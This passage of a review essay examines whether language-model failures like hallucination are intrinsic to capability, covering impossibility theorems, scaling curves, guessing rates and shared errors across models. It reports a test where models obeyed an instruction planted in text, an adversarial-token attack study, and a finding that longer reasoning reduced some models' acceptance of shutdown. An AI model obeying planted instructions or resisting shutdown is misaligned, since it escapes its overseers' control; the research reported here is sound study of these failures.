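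The argument works only for a list of models that a program could generate. Xu and colleagues give the example of all programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which they say includes every current language model. For computable models in general, they prove a weaker result, in which the function f can differ for each model.

They also prove that there can be infinitely many errors. This time they choose the correct answer to each input si to differ from the answers of all the models from h0 to hi. Model h5 is then wrong about s5 and every input after it. Mohsin and colleagues attempt a version that also works for yes-or-no questions, but their proof contains a small mistake. For input k, they reverse the answer of the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so they contradict each model only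 once. The conclusion still holds, because going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would contradict each of them infinitely often.

The weak point is the function f, which Xu and colleagues construct from the models' own answers. Nothing in the proof suggests that birthdays or court cases follow such a function. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, object that this definition of hallucination makes impossibility much easier to prove. If any sequence of 0s and 1s could be the correct one, a model that has seen only the beginning can't know the next digit, so it must fail on some sequences.

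Xu and colleagues give some natural examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than a million billion strings, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so a model with limited running time can't finish the list for large n. But running out of time on such a list has little to do with making up someone's birthday.

The diagonal argument also can't show that hallucination is tied to a capability, because it applies equally to a program that answers "yes" to everything. Mohsin and colleagues nonetheless conclude that "LLM failures scale with capability". One of their other arguments supports the opposite conclusion. There are fewer than 2^(c+1) programs of at most c bits, but 2^N possible answer keys for N yes-or-no questions. If N is greater than c, there are some keys that no program of that size can reproduce. This is a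 real limit on memorising arbitrary facts, but the limit rises as models get larger.

### How often the errors occur

A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still have a very low error rate, because users submit some inputs far more often than others. Suppose that half of all queries are s0, a quarter are s1, an eighth are s2 and so on. The inputs from sm onwards then make up (1/2)^m of all queries.

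| Inputs the model gets wrong | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| s0 and everything after it | 100% |
| s6 and everything after it | 1.6% |
| s10 and everything after it | 0.1% |
| s20 and everything after it | 0.0001% |

All four models fail on infinitely many inputs, but three would meet an error tolerance of 2%. The diagonal argument is compatible with any error rate above zero, so it establishes an intrinsic failure only under a standard that allows no errors.

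This example is adapted from *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* by Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025). They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by finding a single f on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They then prove that, given enough correct data, a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question.

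The training method is deliberately crude. It produces a program that stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough dataset will contain nearly everything that users ask. A blank counts as an error unless it is an acceptable answer, so the program can't get a low error rate just by returning blanks.

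The proof assumes that all the training answers are correct and that the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions. It also assumes an amount of training data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are about 4 × 10^28 20-character strings of letters and spaces, far more than anyone could collect. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case unless it exploits some regularity in language. Real models do exploit such regularities, but the theorem doesn't show how much that reduces the data they need.

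The reply therefore refutes the claim that computability makes a noticeable rate of hallucination unavoidable, but it doesn't show that a developer with a real budget can get the rate below 2%. F* falls toward zero if the budget is unlimited, and its value at any actual budget has to be determined empirically.

### Valid output and full coverage

Another group of theorems comes closer to showing that a failure is intrinsic to a capability. They concern the tension between producing only valid output and covering the full range of valid output. For example, a chatbot that always replied "I am a language model" would never hallucinate, but it would be useless.

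Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this tension as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. They define a "language" as any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. An opponent secretly picks a target language from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a string that the opponent hasn't yet revealed, and it is never told whether its output was valid. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the target.

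Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A generator in this setting can therefore stop hallucinating altogether. But their algorithm may do so by drawing on an ever narrower part of the target, and they left open whether this narrowing was necessary.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) includes an example with integers in place of sentences. The candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer i, the set of integers from i upward. If the opponent has revealed 5, 7 and 12, the number 13 is valid whichever candidate is the target. A generator that always adds one to the largest number so far will never be wrong, but it will never produce 4, even if 4 is in the target set.

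Now suppose the generator offers a whole set of numbers at each step and tries to cover everything valid. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the target started at 0. If the generator never stops offering −1, it will produce invalid output forever on that target. If it stops, the opponent reveals −1 and continues as if the target started there, until the generator stops offering −2. If the generator stops each time this is repeated, the opponent eventually reveals every integer. The target is then the set of all integers, and the generator has wrongly excluded a valid number infinitely many times.

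Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this conflict arises even when the examples are drawn at random, and that it affects any generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do. It occurs for every list of candidates except those from which a learner could eventually identify the target using valid examples alone, and few interesting lists allow that. In a later paper, they removed the restriction on the type of generator and showed that letting the generator miss a finite number of strings helps very little.

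This theorem fits the definition of an intrinsic failure. The capability c is the breadth of a generator's output, and the failure is invalid output. A narrow generator can avoid invalid output completely, but one with full breadth can't, so the failure comes with the capability.

However, most users need much less than full breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) proved in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* that a generator can cover half of the target while eventually producing only valid output, and that no algorithm can guarantee more. The other half is missing mostly because the rules give the generator no credit for strings that the opponent reveals first. The opponent could reveal about half of the target's strings first even if the generator knew the target.

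A generator can cover half of the target on average and still leave large gaps. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei measure coverage within every large region of the target instead of overall. For some lists of candidates, the coverage that a valid generator can guarantee by this measure falls to zero, so the generator may cover almost none of some arbitrarily large regions. Kleinberg and Wei compare these regions to topics or styles that a language model neglects.

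The conflict also depends on training with only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that full breadth and validity are compatible for every countable list if the training data also include invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the integer example, learning that 0 is valid and −1 is not would identify the target immediately. Post-training can supply this kind of feedback, so the impossibility theorem doesn't show that the failure is intrinsic when the investigator is allowed to change the training data.

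The theorem also does not bound an error rate, because it counts any invalid string that the generator could produce, however unlikely. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study rates in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. A generator that erred at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on would make infinitely many errors but only seven in the first million steps, and its long-run error rate would be zero. For every rate above zero, up to 100%, they construct a collection of languages on which a generator can keep its errors to that rate but no lower. These collections are uncountable, meaning that their languages cannot all be put in a numbered list. The languages that computer programs can define do fit in such a list, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes only finitely many errors on any of them.

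### Can a finite set of repairs be enough?

Developers usually deal with failures by adding repairs, such as a calculator for arithmetic or a check on the output's format. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) ask whether a finite set of repairs could ever be enough.

Arbuzov and colleagues first consider a domain that keeps producing new kinds of failure, each of which escapes any finite set of repairs that handles all the earlier kinds. No finite set of repairs can bring every kind of failure below the tolerance there. The proof is short because the premise nearly implies the conclusion, and whether open-ended use of language models satisfies that premise is an empirical question. As they point out, the result also concerns each kind of failure separately, so the remaining kinds could be so rare that the overall failure rate is tiny.

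They are more hopeful about bounded deployments, where the tasks, users, source documents, output formats and standards of judgment stay fixed for some period, as in the review of contracts from a single jurisdiction. They expect failures there to fit a short list of types that developers can work through. In support, they cite a survey of 83 models that sorted failures into 17 categories, and a study of a coding test in which two error types made up 86% of failures.

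The coding figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Python reports an AssertionError, one of the two types, when a program's output fails a check, so this type can cover many unrelated mistakes that need different repairs. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that published categories are only a rough guide to the underlying kinds of failure.

They also estimate how many repairs a deployment needs. If the catalogue contains |C| kinds of failure, the model currently fails at a rate e on difficult decisions and the target rate is ε, then a sufficient number of repairs is

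m ≥ |C|^(1 − ε/e).

With 17 kinds of failure, a current failure rate of 10% and a target of 2%, the formula gives 17^0.8, or about 9.6, so ten repairs are enough. But the target applies to each difficult decision, not to the whole answer. If an answer involves 20 such decisions, a 2% failure rate on each leaves about a third of answers with an error. Getting the rate for whole answers down to 2% would require about 0.1% per decision, which, by the same formula, would take all 17 repairs.

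| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No finite set of repairs covers a domain that keeps producing new kinds of failure | Proved, given that premise |
| A bounded deployment has a finite catalogue of failures | Assumed |
| New kinds of failure turn up ever more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of failures seen | Assumed, with a rate estimated from three sets of published error categories |
| Ten repairs are enough in the example above | Derived from an assumed curve for how much each repair covers |

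A team can test the second and third claims on its own product by sorting failures as they come in and counting how many new kinds appear in each batch. Arbuzov and colleagues knew of no published curve of such counts for any catalogue of language-model errors. If their estimated rate is right, a team would have to observe about 15 times as many failures to find five more kinds. The team also has to restart the count when the deployment changes, for instance when contracts begin to arrive from another jurisdiction.

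### Questions to ask of a theorem

Before relying on an impossibility theorem, an investigator should check which inputs and models it covers, whether those models may abstain or use tools, and whether it bounds the rate of failure. The halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, shows how much these details matter. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

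Mohsin and colleagues prove that any model that answers whether a program will halt will be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could store the right answers to those in a table and use the model for the rest. The combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They argue that the result matters in practice because people ask models whether a loop will terminate.

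The theorem covers all possible programs, though, while a code-review tool sees programs that people have written, and many of their loops obviously stop after going through a list. The theorem does apply to every computable model, including one with tools, because a model that can run code is still a computer program. Factual questions are different, and Xu and colleagues concede that their own theorem for computable models doesn't apply when a model gets information about the correct answers from an outside source such as a database.

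The result in Mohsin and colleagues' paper depends on requiring the model to answer yes or no. A tool that is allowed to abstain could run the program for a minute, report that it stops if it finishes in that time, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never give a wrong answer, but it would never recognise an infinite loop unless its developers added other checks.

Finally, Turing's theorem doesn't give an error rate. Kalai and colleagues' bound on hallucination after pretraining does give one, but only for models whose probabilities are close to calibrated. A team that tolerates 2% wrong answers about loops couldn't use Turing's theorem to tell whether its tool qualifies, and would have to measure the error rate on the code its users submit.

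## How does the failure change with capability?

A failure rate measured on today's models is a poor guide to future models. Investigators can get some idea of what to expect by checking how the rate has changed as models improved.

To run the test, investigators choose a measure of capability, usually a model's number of weights, the amount of computing used to train it, its score on general benchmarks or the length of its reasoning before it answers. They then give the same tasks, with the same prompts and settings, to models at several levels of that measure and plot the results as a scaling curve.

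Models can rank differently by size than by training compute. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists two DeepMind models, Gopher with 280 billion weights and Chinchilla with 70 billion, that took about the same amount of computing to train. Gopher is far to the right of Chinchilla on a graph with size on the horizontal axis, but the two are at about the same horizontal position if the axis shows training compute.

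### Reading the curve

Researchers usually plot the score, so the names of the curves describe how performance changes. On a "U-shaped" curve, for example, performance gets worse and then recovers.

| Failure rate as capability grows | Usual name | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Standard scaling | Better models will fail less without special effort |
| Stays level | Flat scaling | Capability alone does not cure the failure |
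| Rises | Inverse scaling | Something that grows with capability may cause the failure |
| Rises, then falls | U-shaped scaling | Mid-sized models learn a misleading shortcut that larger ones avoid |
| Falls, then rises | Inverted-U scaling | Models learn the task, then gain an ability that interferes with it |

A failure can become less common as models scale and still be too expensive to fix by scaling. If the failure rate is 8% and halves with every tenfold increase in training compute, reducing it to 2% takes a hundred times as much compute, which few developers can afford.

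If the failure rate stays flat as models become more capable, that shows only that increasing capability in the usual way won't fix the failure. Larger models kept failing at long multiplication, for instance, but a different kind of training can still fix failures that increasing size does not. A failure rate that rises with capability is stronger evidence that the two are linked, but investigators still have to identify the ability responsible and check that the failure appears when models acquire it.

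None of these curves measures F\*(c), the lowest failure rate that developers can reach at a required capability, because they show only the models that developers have trained. Even if a curve rises, one highly capable model with a low failure rate would show that the failure is fixable at that level of capability and below.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest produced the best-known collection of rising failure rates. Entrants each submitted at least 300 test questions and a plot of the trend on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on other families of models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, to check whether the trend was specific to GPT-3.

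The contest organizers received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes. They gave no higher prizes, mostly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would do harm in practice. The tasks were generally easy for people, and contract workers agreed with the intended answers on at least 98% of the questions they checked from each task.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example | Tempting wrong answer |
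|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | Write a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow" | "fonder" |
| The model imitates human mistakes | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | "No" |
| The model does an easier task that resembles the real one | Is a beagle *not* a type of dog, or *not* a type of pigeon? | "dog" |
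| Correct examples in the prompt suggest a false rule | Was it right to take a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, given that it won? | "Yes" |

In the betting task, the prompt first gives ten examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. Judging a bet only by its outcome gives the right answer for all ten examples but the wrong answer to the last question. Small models did no better than chance because they picked up neither the real rule nor this false one. Larger models picked up the false rule and did worse than chance.

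Wei and colleagues tested whether the failures in these curves would get worse with further scaling, using Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion weights and used between four and five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance on six of the eleven tasks fell at first but rose again in the largest model. One other task improved throughout, and only four still showed inverse scaling.

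The earlier agreement between model families was less informative than it seemed, even though the families came from different companies. None included a model trained with more than about a fifth to a quarter of the compute used for the largest PaLM model, so testing them could not reveal a change beyond that point. The organisers had also selected tasks on which performance declined over the range they could test, so some reversals were likely once someone tested beyond that range.

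Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are good enough to do the easier task but not the real one, while the largest can ignore the easier task. They did not test this explanation. An upturn also does not mean the model has solved the task. On several of the six tasks, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, and the best result on the negated questions, such as those about beagles, was close to chance.

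Even the baseline can be misleading. In the logic task about John's dog, the right answer to every question was "Yes", so a small model that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100% without any reasoning. Its score would then fall once it started reasoning about the questions and got some wrong.

GPT-4's results also conflicted with the new classifications. It did well at choosing useful new information, one of the four tasks on which PaLM had kept getting worse. But it did worse than every GPT-3 model on the altered quotes task, which Wei and colleagues had classified as U-shaped. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4 results for only some of the tasks and knew little about how OpenAI had trained it, so we can't reliably use these results to extend the older curves.

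A small change to the prompt also changed how accuracy varied with model size. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the curves for all four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat, and the largest model improved on all four. When the example also included the reasoning behind its answer, accuracy rose with size on four tasks, including the negated questions, and models of every size got nearly all the logic questions right.

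Adding examples to the prompt did not always help. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, examples made every model worse at rounding numbers to significant figures. Still, adding a single example is much easier than moving to a larger model, and its effect shows that some of the original curves reflected how models understood a prompt without examples more than what they could do.

The contest also produced an inverted-U curve, on a task that asked models to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. The last sentence contained a planted instruction. The smallest models could not do the task. Performance improved as training compute rose to about 10^21 arithmetic operations, then fell as models began to follow the planted instruction.

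This failure is plausibly linked to a useful ability, since a model has to understand an instruction before it can wrongly obey it. Tests on only the smallest models would have suggested that the failure disappears with scale. But a solved example turned the curve upward again on this task and three others, so a repair may work even on a failure that capability helps to cause.

### Longer reasoning

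Reasoning time is the one measure of capability that investigators can change while keeping the weights fixed, which rules out differences in training as an explanation. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied it for nine models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Longer reasoning did little harm on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, so they wrote new tasks on which it might be harmful.

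In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a prompt that mentioned an apple and an orange, along with as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were. The model was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time after long reasoning. In its written reasoning, it often reached the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

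OpenAI's o3 was less prone to this mistake but made a different one. When a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, o3 tended to apply the paradox's complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements to the question helped, apparently because they made the resemblance harder to recognise.

With reasoning switched off, Opus 4 can count fruit without being distracted. This is a clean counterexample for that task because the weights are the same, but it would not be one for a task that needs long reasoning. A developer could use software to send simple questions to the model with reasoning switched off, provided that the software can tell which questions are simple.

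Gema and colleagues ran the experiment in two ways. They either set a budget for reasoning or let each model decide how long to reason, in which case they collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter with the longer ones. When DeepSeek R1 decided for itself, its accuracy on the fruit task with five distractions fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. There was no such drop when the researchers set the budget. Models may reason for longer on attempts that are already going wrong, so the extra length may not have caused all of R1's errors.

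The effects also varied between models on questions about being shut down. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and hardly changed for R1. Gema and colleagues describe such effects as specific to the model and the task, which suggests that longer reasoning does not inevitably produce them.

Some of the failures also had simple fixes. When models predicted students' grades from facts about the students' lives, long reasoning led several models to rely too much on sleep and stress and too little on hours of study. Showing the models other students' grades largely corrected this.

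Training can also help. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made an untrained audio model's accuracy collapse, and that accuracy was still volatile after a standard form of reinforcement learning. When the researchers based the rewards on the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for excessive reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

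### Systematic and random errors

Two models can have the same failure rate but need different repairs. Suppose that each answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. One always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, while the other has a 10% chance of error on every question. Taking the majority of five independent answers to each question would leave the first model's error rate at 10% but cut the second's to about 0.9%. The second model would then meet a 2% tolerance, using five times as much computation.

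Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the balance between these kinds of error changes as models improve. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Under squared error, the erratic model above has a bias² of 0.1² = 0.01 and a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so 90% of its error is random, compared with 0% for the consistent model.

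Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as random or more so, though this trend was noisy.

Reasoning length had a clearer effect. Across Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, the random share of errors was larger on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were still more random, although they were correct about as often.

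On hard tasks, greater capability reduced systematic error faster than random error, so random error made up a larger share of a smaller total. For example, if bias² falls from 10 to 2 and variance falls from 10 to 6, the random share rises from 50% to 75% even though both kinds of error have fallen.

Distinguishing bias from variance is still useful for choosing a repair. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works when a model can answer a question again from the beginning, but not when an agent has already deleted a file.

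Nearly all the main tests had clear right answers, and the researchers saw no serious mismatch between what the models were trained to do and what people wanted from them. Where there is a mismatch, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve. One example would be guessing when answers are graded only as right or wrong, because a better-trained model follows the faulty incentive more closely.

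### Model size and resistance to attack

New commercial models usually differ from old ones in their data and training as well as their size, so comparing successive releases can't isolate the effect of any one change. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem by using Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same public text. The study remains a useful baseline for whether size alone makes models harder to attack.

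Howe and colleagues adapted the models to classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email was spam. The main attack searched for ten tokens that would change the model's answer when added to the end of the text. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that they didn't mistake poor classification ability for vulnerability to the attack.

Larger models were often harder to attack, but not consistently. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model (7.6 million weights) but less than 20% of the time against the largest (nearly 12 billion). On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth its size. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

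Training on examples of the attack had a much larger effect than increasing model size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The uneven benefit from size therefore did not mean that the weakness was intrinsic. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same resistance, although training them took more computing.

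Even after the repair, models of every size failed to resist reliably when Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens from the end of the text to the beginning. Attackers also gained more than defenders when both doubled their computing. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually come out ahead, but that forecast extrapolates beyond the models tested. Later tests of prompt injection have also found only a weak link between capability and resistance.

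### Harder tasks and changing denominators

Failure rates from actual use are also hard to compare, because people give better models harder tasks. Suppose that an old model fails on 15% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and that 10% of its tasks are hard. Its overall failure rate is 19.5%. A new model fails on 10% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, but 60% of its tasks are hard. Its overall failure rate is 28%, although it is better at both kinds of task. Testing both models on the same tasks removes this effect.

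A fixed set of tasks does not help if the rate's denominator changes with capability. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and allows them to decline. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, which is different from how often it is wrong across all questions.

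| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Newer model | 80 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 75% |

In this invented example, an older and a newer model each answer 100 questions. The newer model makes half as many errors, but its guessing rate rises from 50% to 75%. It would be safer for someone who relies on every answer, but the higher guessing rate gives reason to worry about whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge.

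Real results show a similar contrast. Claude Fable 5.2 led the benchmark, answering 79% of questions correctly for a net score of 67 (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong). It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, but to roughly 57% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

Some tiny models guess far less. LFM3-1.7B had a guessing rate of 8%, and Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on an earlier version of the test. A model that knows very little can still get such a rate by declining to answer almost everything it doesn't know, so these models are not clear counterexamples for a user who needs many correct answers.

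### Guessing rates among leading models

Comparisons between leading models are more informative. The guessing rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The general score is from the firm's index of nine benchmarks.

| Model | Reasoning effort | General score | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
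| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | Above 60 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 59 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 60 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 53 on an earlier edition | 4% |

Carbon and Opus 5.5 have almost the same general score, but Opus guesses more than four times as often. Argon's general score is harder to compare because Artificial Analysis later revised the index. But in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put it level with GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model whose guessing rate was 51% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm changed the questions between the two guessing tests, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 51% and 4%.

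The denominator doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-6.2 Astra answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, so it lacked a correct answer on at least 21% of questions. With a guessing rate of 59%, it must have been wrong on at least 12% of all questions. Carbon could have been wrong on at most 11%, and only if it had answered none correctly. If it answered 60% correctly, it was wrong on about 4%.

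The models' effort settings were not identical, so part of the gap between the Gemini models and the others might come from how long each model reasoned. Carbon's guessing rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. But that increase is small compared with the difference between 11% and 50%.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a high guessing rate comes with general capability at this level, but weaker evidence against the claim that it comes with factual knowledge. Carbon led the benchmark's net score in October, but GPT-6.2 Astra later answered more questions correctly, so Carbon isn't a clean counterexample for a user who needs that many correct answers.

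Changes within each company's models also suggest that training matters, though they can't separate its effect from that of capability. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88% on an early version of the test. The next Gemini model's rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points.

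In September, OpenAI and Google had models with about the same general score but very different guessing rates, so capability alone can't explain why Google's rate fell to 4%. If either company's results were plotted separately against general score, greater capability would appear to be fixing the failure.

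## Does the failure recur in independently trained models?

Finding the gap between OpenAI's and Google's guessing rates required comparing models from both companies. The test for recurrence makes this kind of comparison systematically. Investigators give several separately trained models the same items under the same conditions and record which items each model gets wrong. They then compare the number of shared errors with the number expected if the models' errors were independent.

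A failure mode can recur even if no two models fail on the same item. For example, one model may make up a birthday for a minor poet and another may make one up for a retired judge. If both models make up birthdays at rates above the tolerance, the failure mode has recurred. Counting shared errors helps show whether the same inputs trigger the failure in both models. If they do, that suggests a common cause and makes it harder to use one model to catch the other's mistakes.

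### Counting shared errors

Let p1 and p2 be the shares of items that two models get wrong. If their errors are independent, both models will be wrong on a share p1·p2 of the items. In general, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out, the share is

FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2)).

FA stands for false agreement, because Gorbett and colleagues study cases where two models both accept a false claim. The formula holds for any record of right and wrong answers. ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two models' results, with each item scored 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The correlation is zero when the errors are independent and positive when the models tend to fail on the same items.

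Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of items and the other on 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of items. The overlap can be at most 5%, which happens when the worse model is also wrong on every item the better model gets wrong.

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Better model's errors that the other gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
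| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

The overlap can therefore vary tenfold while both error rates stay the same. A developer might repair some of the errors by running both models on true-or-false questions and having a person settle every disagreement. If the person is always right, only the shared errors remain. For a tolerated error rate of 2%, this repair works only when ρ is below about 0.23.

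Two models may both fail a multiple-choice question just because it is hard. If they also choose the same wrong answer, a shared cause is more likely, though it may lie in the question rather than the models.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced 33%. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

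Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on errors more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. This could mean that developers are converging on the same methods. But more accurate models make fewer errors, and a larger share of those errors may come from misleading or mislabelled questions. The trend therefore doesn't show that capability causes shared failures.

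The 33% baseline also assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, but question writers try to make at least one of them look right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a better baseline, which takes the wrong answers other models gave to each question and estimates from them how often two models would agree by chance.

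To predict which models would share errors, they then collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's replies compressed together, adjusting for length and the characters used. Pairs whose replies had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, but the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for their dissimilar replies gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar ability, so some of the overlap in errors depends on which models the investigator picks.

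Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, does less to avoid shared errors than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

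The formula explains why the shared errors hardly changed. Correlation accounted for only about half of the overlap, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. Two of the five families each contained a single, relatively inaccurate model, which appeared only in cross-family pairs and raised the error rate of those pairs. Even without those two families, the shared error rate was at most about one percentage point lower for cross-family pairs than for same-family pairs. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an investigator learns more by measuring a pair than by checking who made the models.

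### Why recurrence is weak evidence

If the answer key has errors, the most accurate models will appear to share a failure. Two perfect models would both be marked wrong on every mislabelled item and on no others, so their measured error correlation would be exactly 1. The first labels to check are therefore those on items that nearly every model gets wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 failed on only five questions. One of these depended on a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose something more concrete. Another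 question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one model gave the expected answer.

Bad items don't explain all shared errors, however. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports results on Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unfamiliar quantities. Across 105 pairs of models, average errors on each item had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. An audit marked 5.5% of the items as possibly mislabelled, but removing them changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. The random variation in each model's repeated answers was almost uncorrelated between models, so the error they shared was systematic.

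Investigators can also find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. This method finds only contradictions, so it can't distinguish two models that accept only the false claim from two that accept only the true one.

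Even a real shared error may come from something developers could change. Most developers train on much of the same web text, so a popular misconception can reach every model. Most also split text into tokens, which contributes to models' trouble with counting letters. A failure at long multiplication that appears in many models may also come from a shared way of training. Developers use similar post-training methods and compare their models on the same benchmarks. Some train on text that other models wrote, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5, so a mistake can pass from one developer's model to another's.

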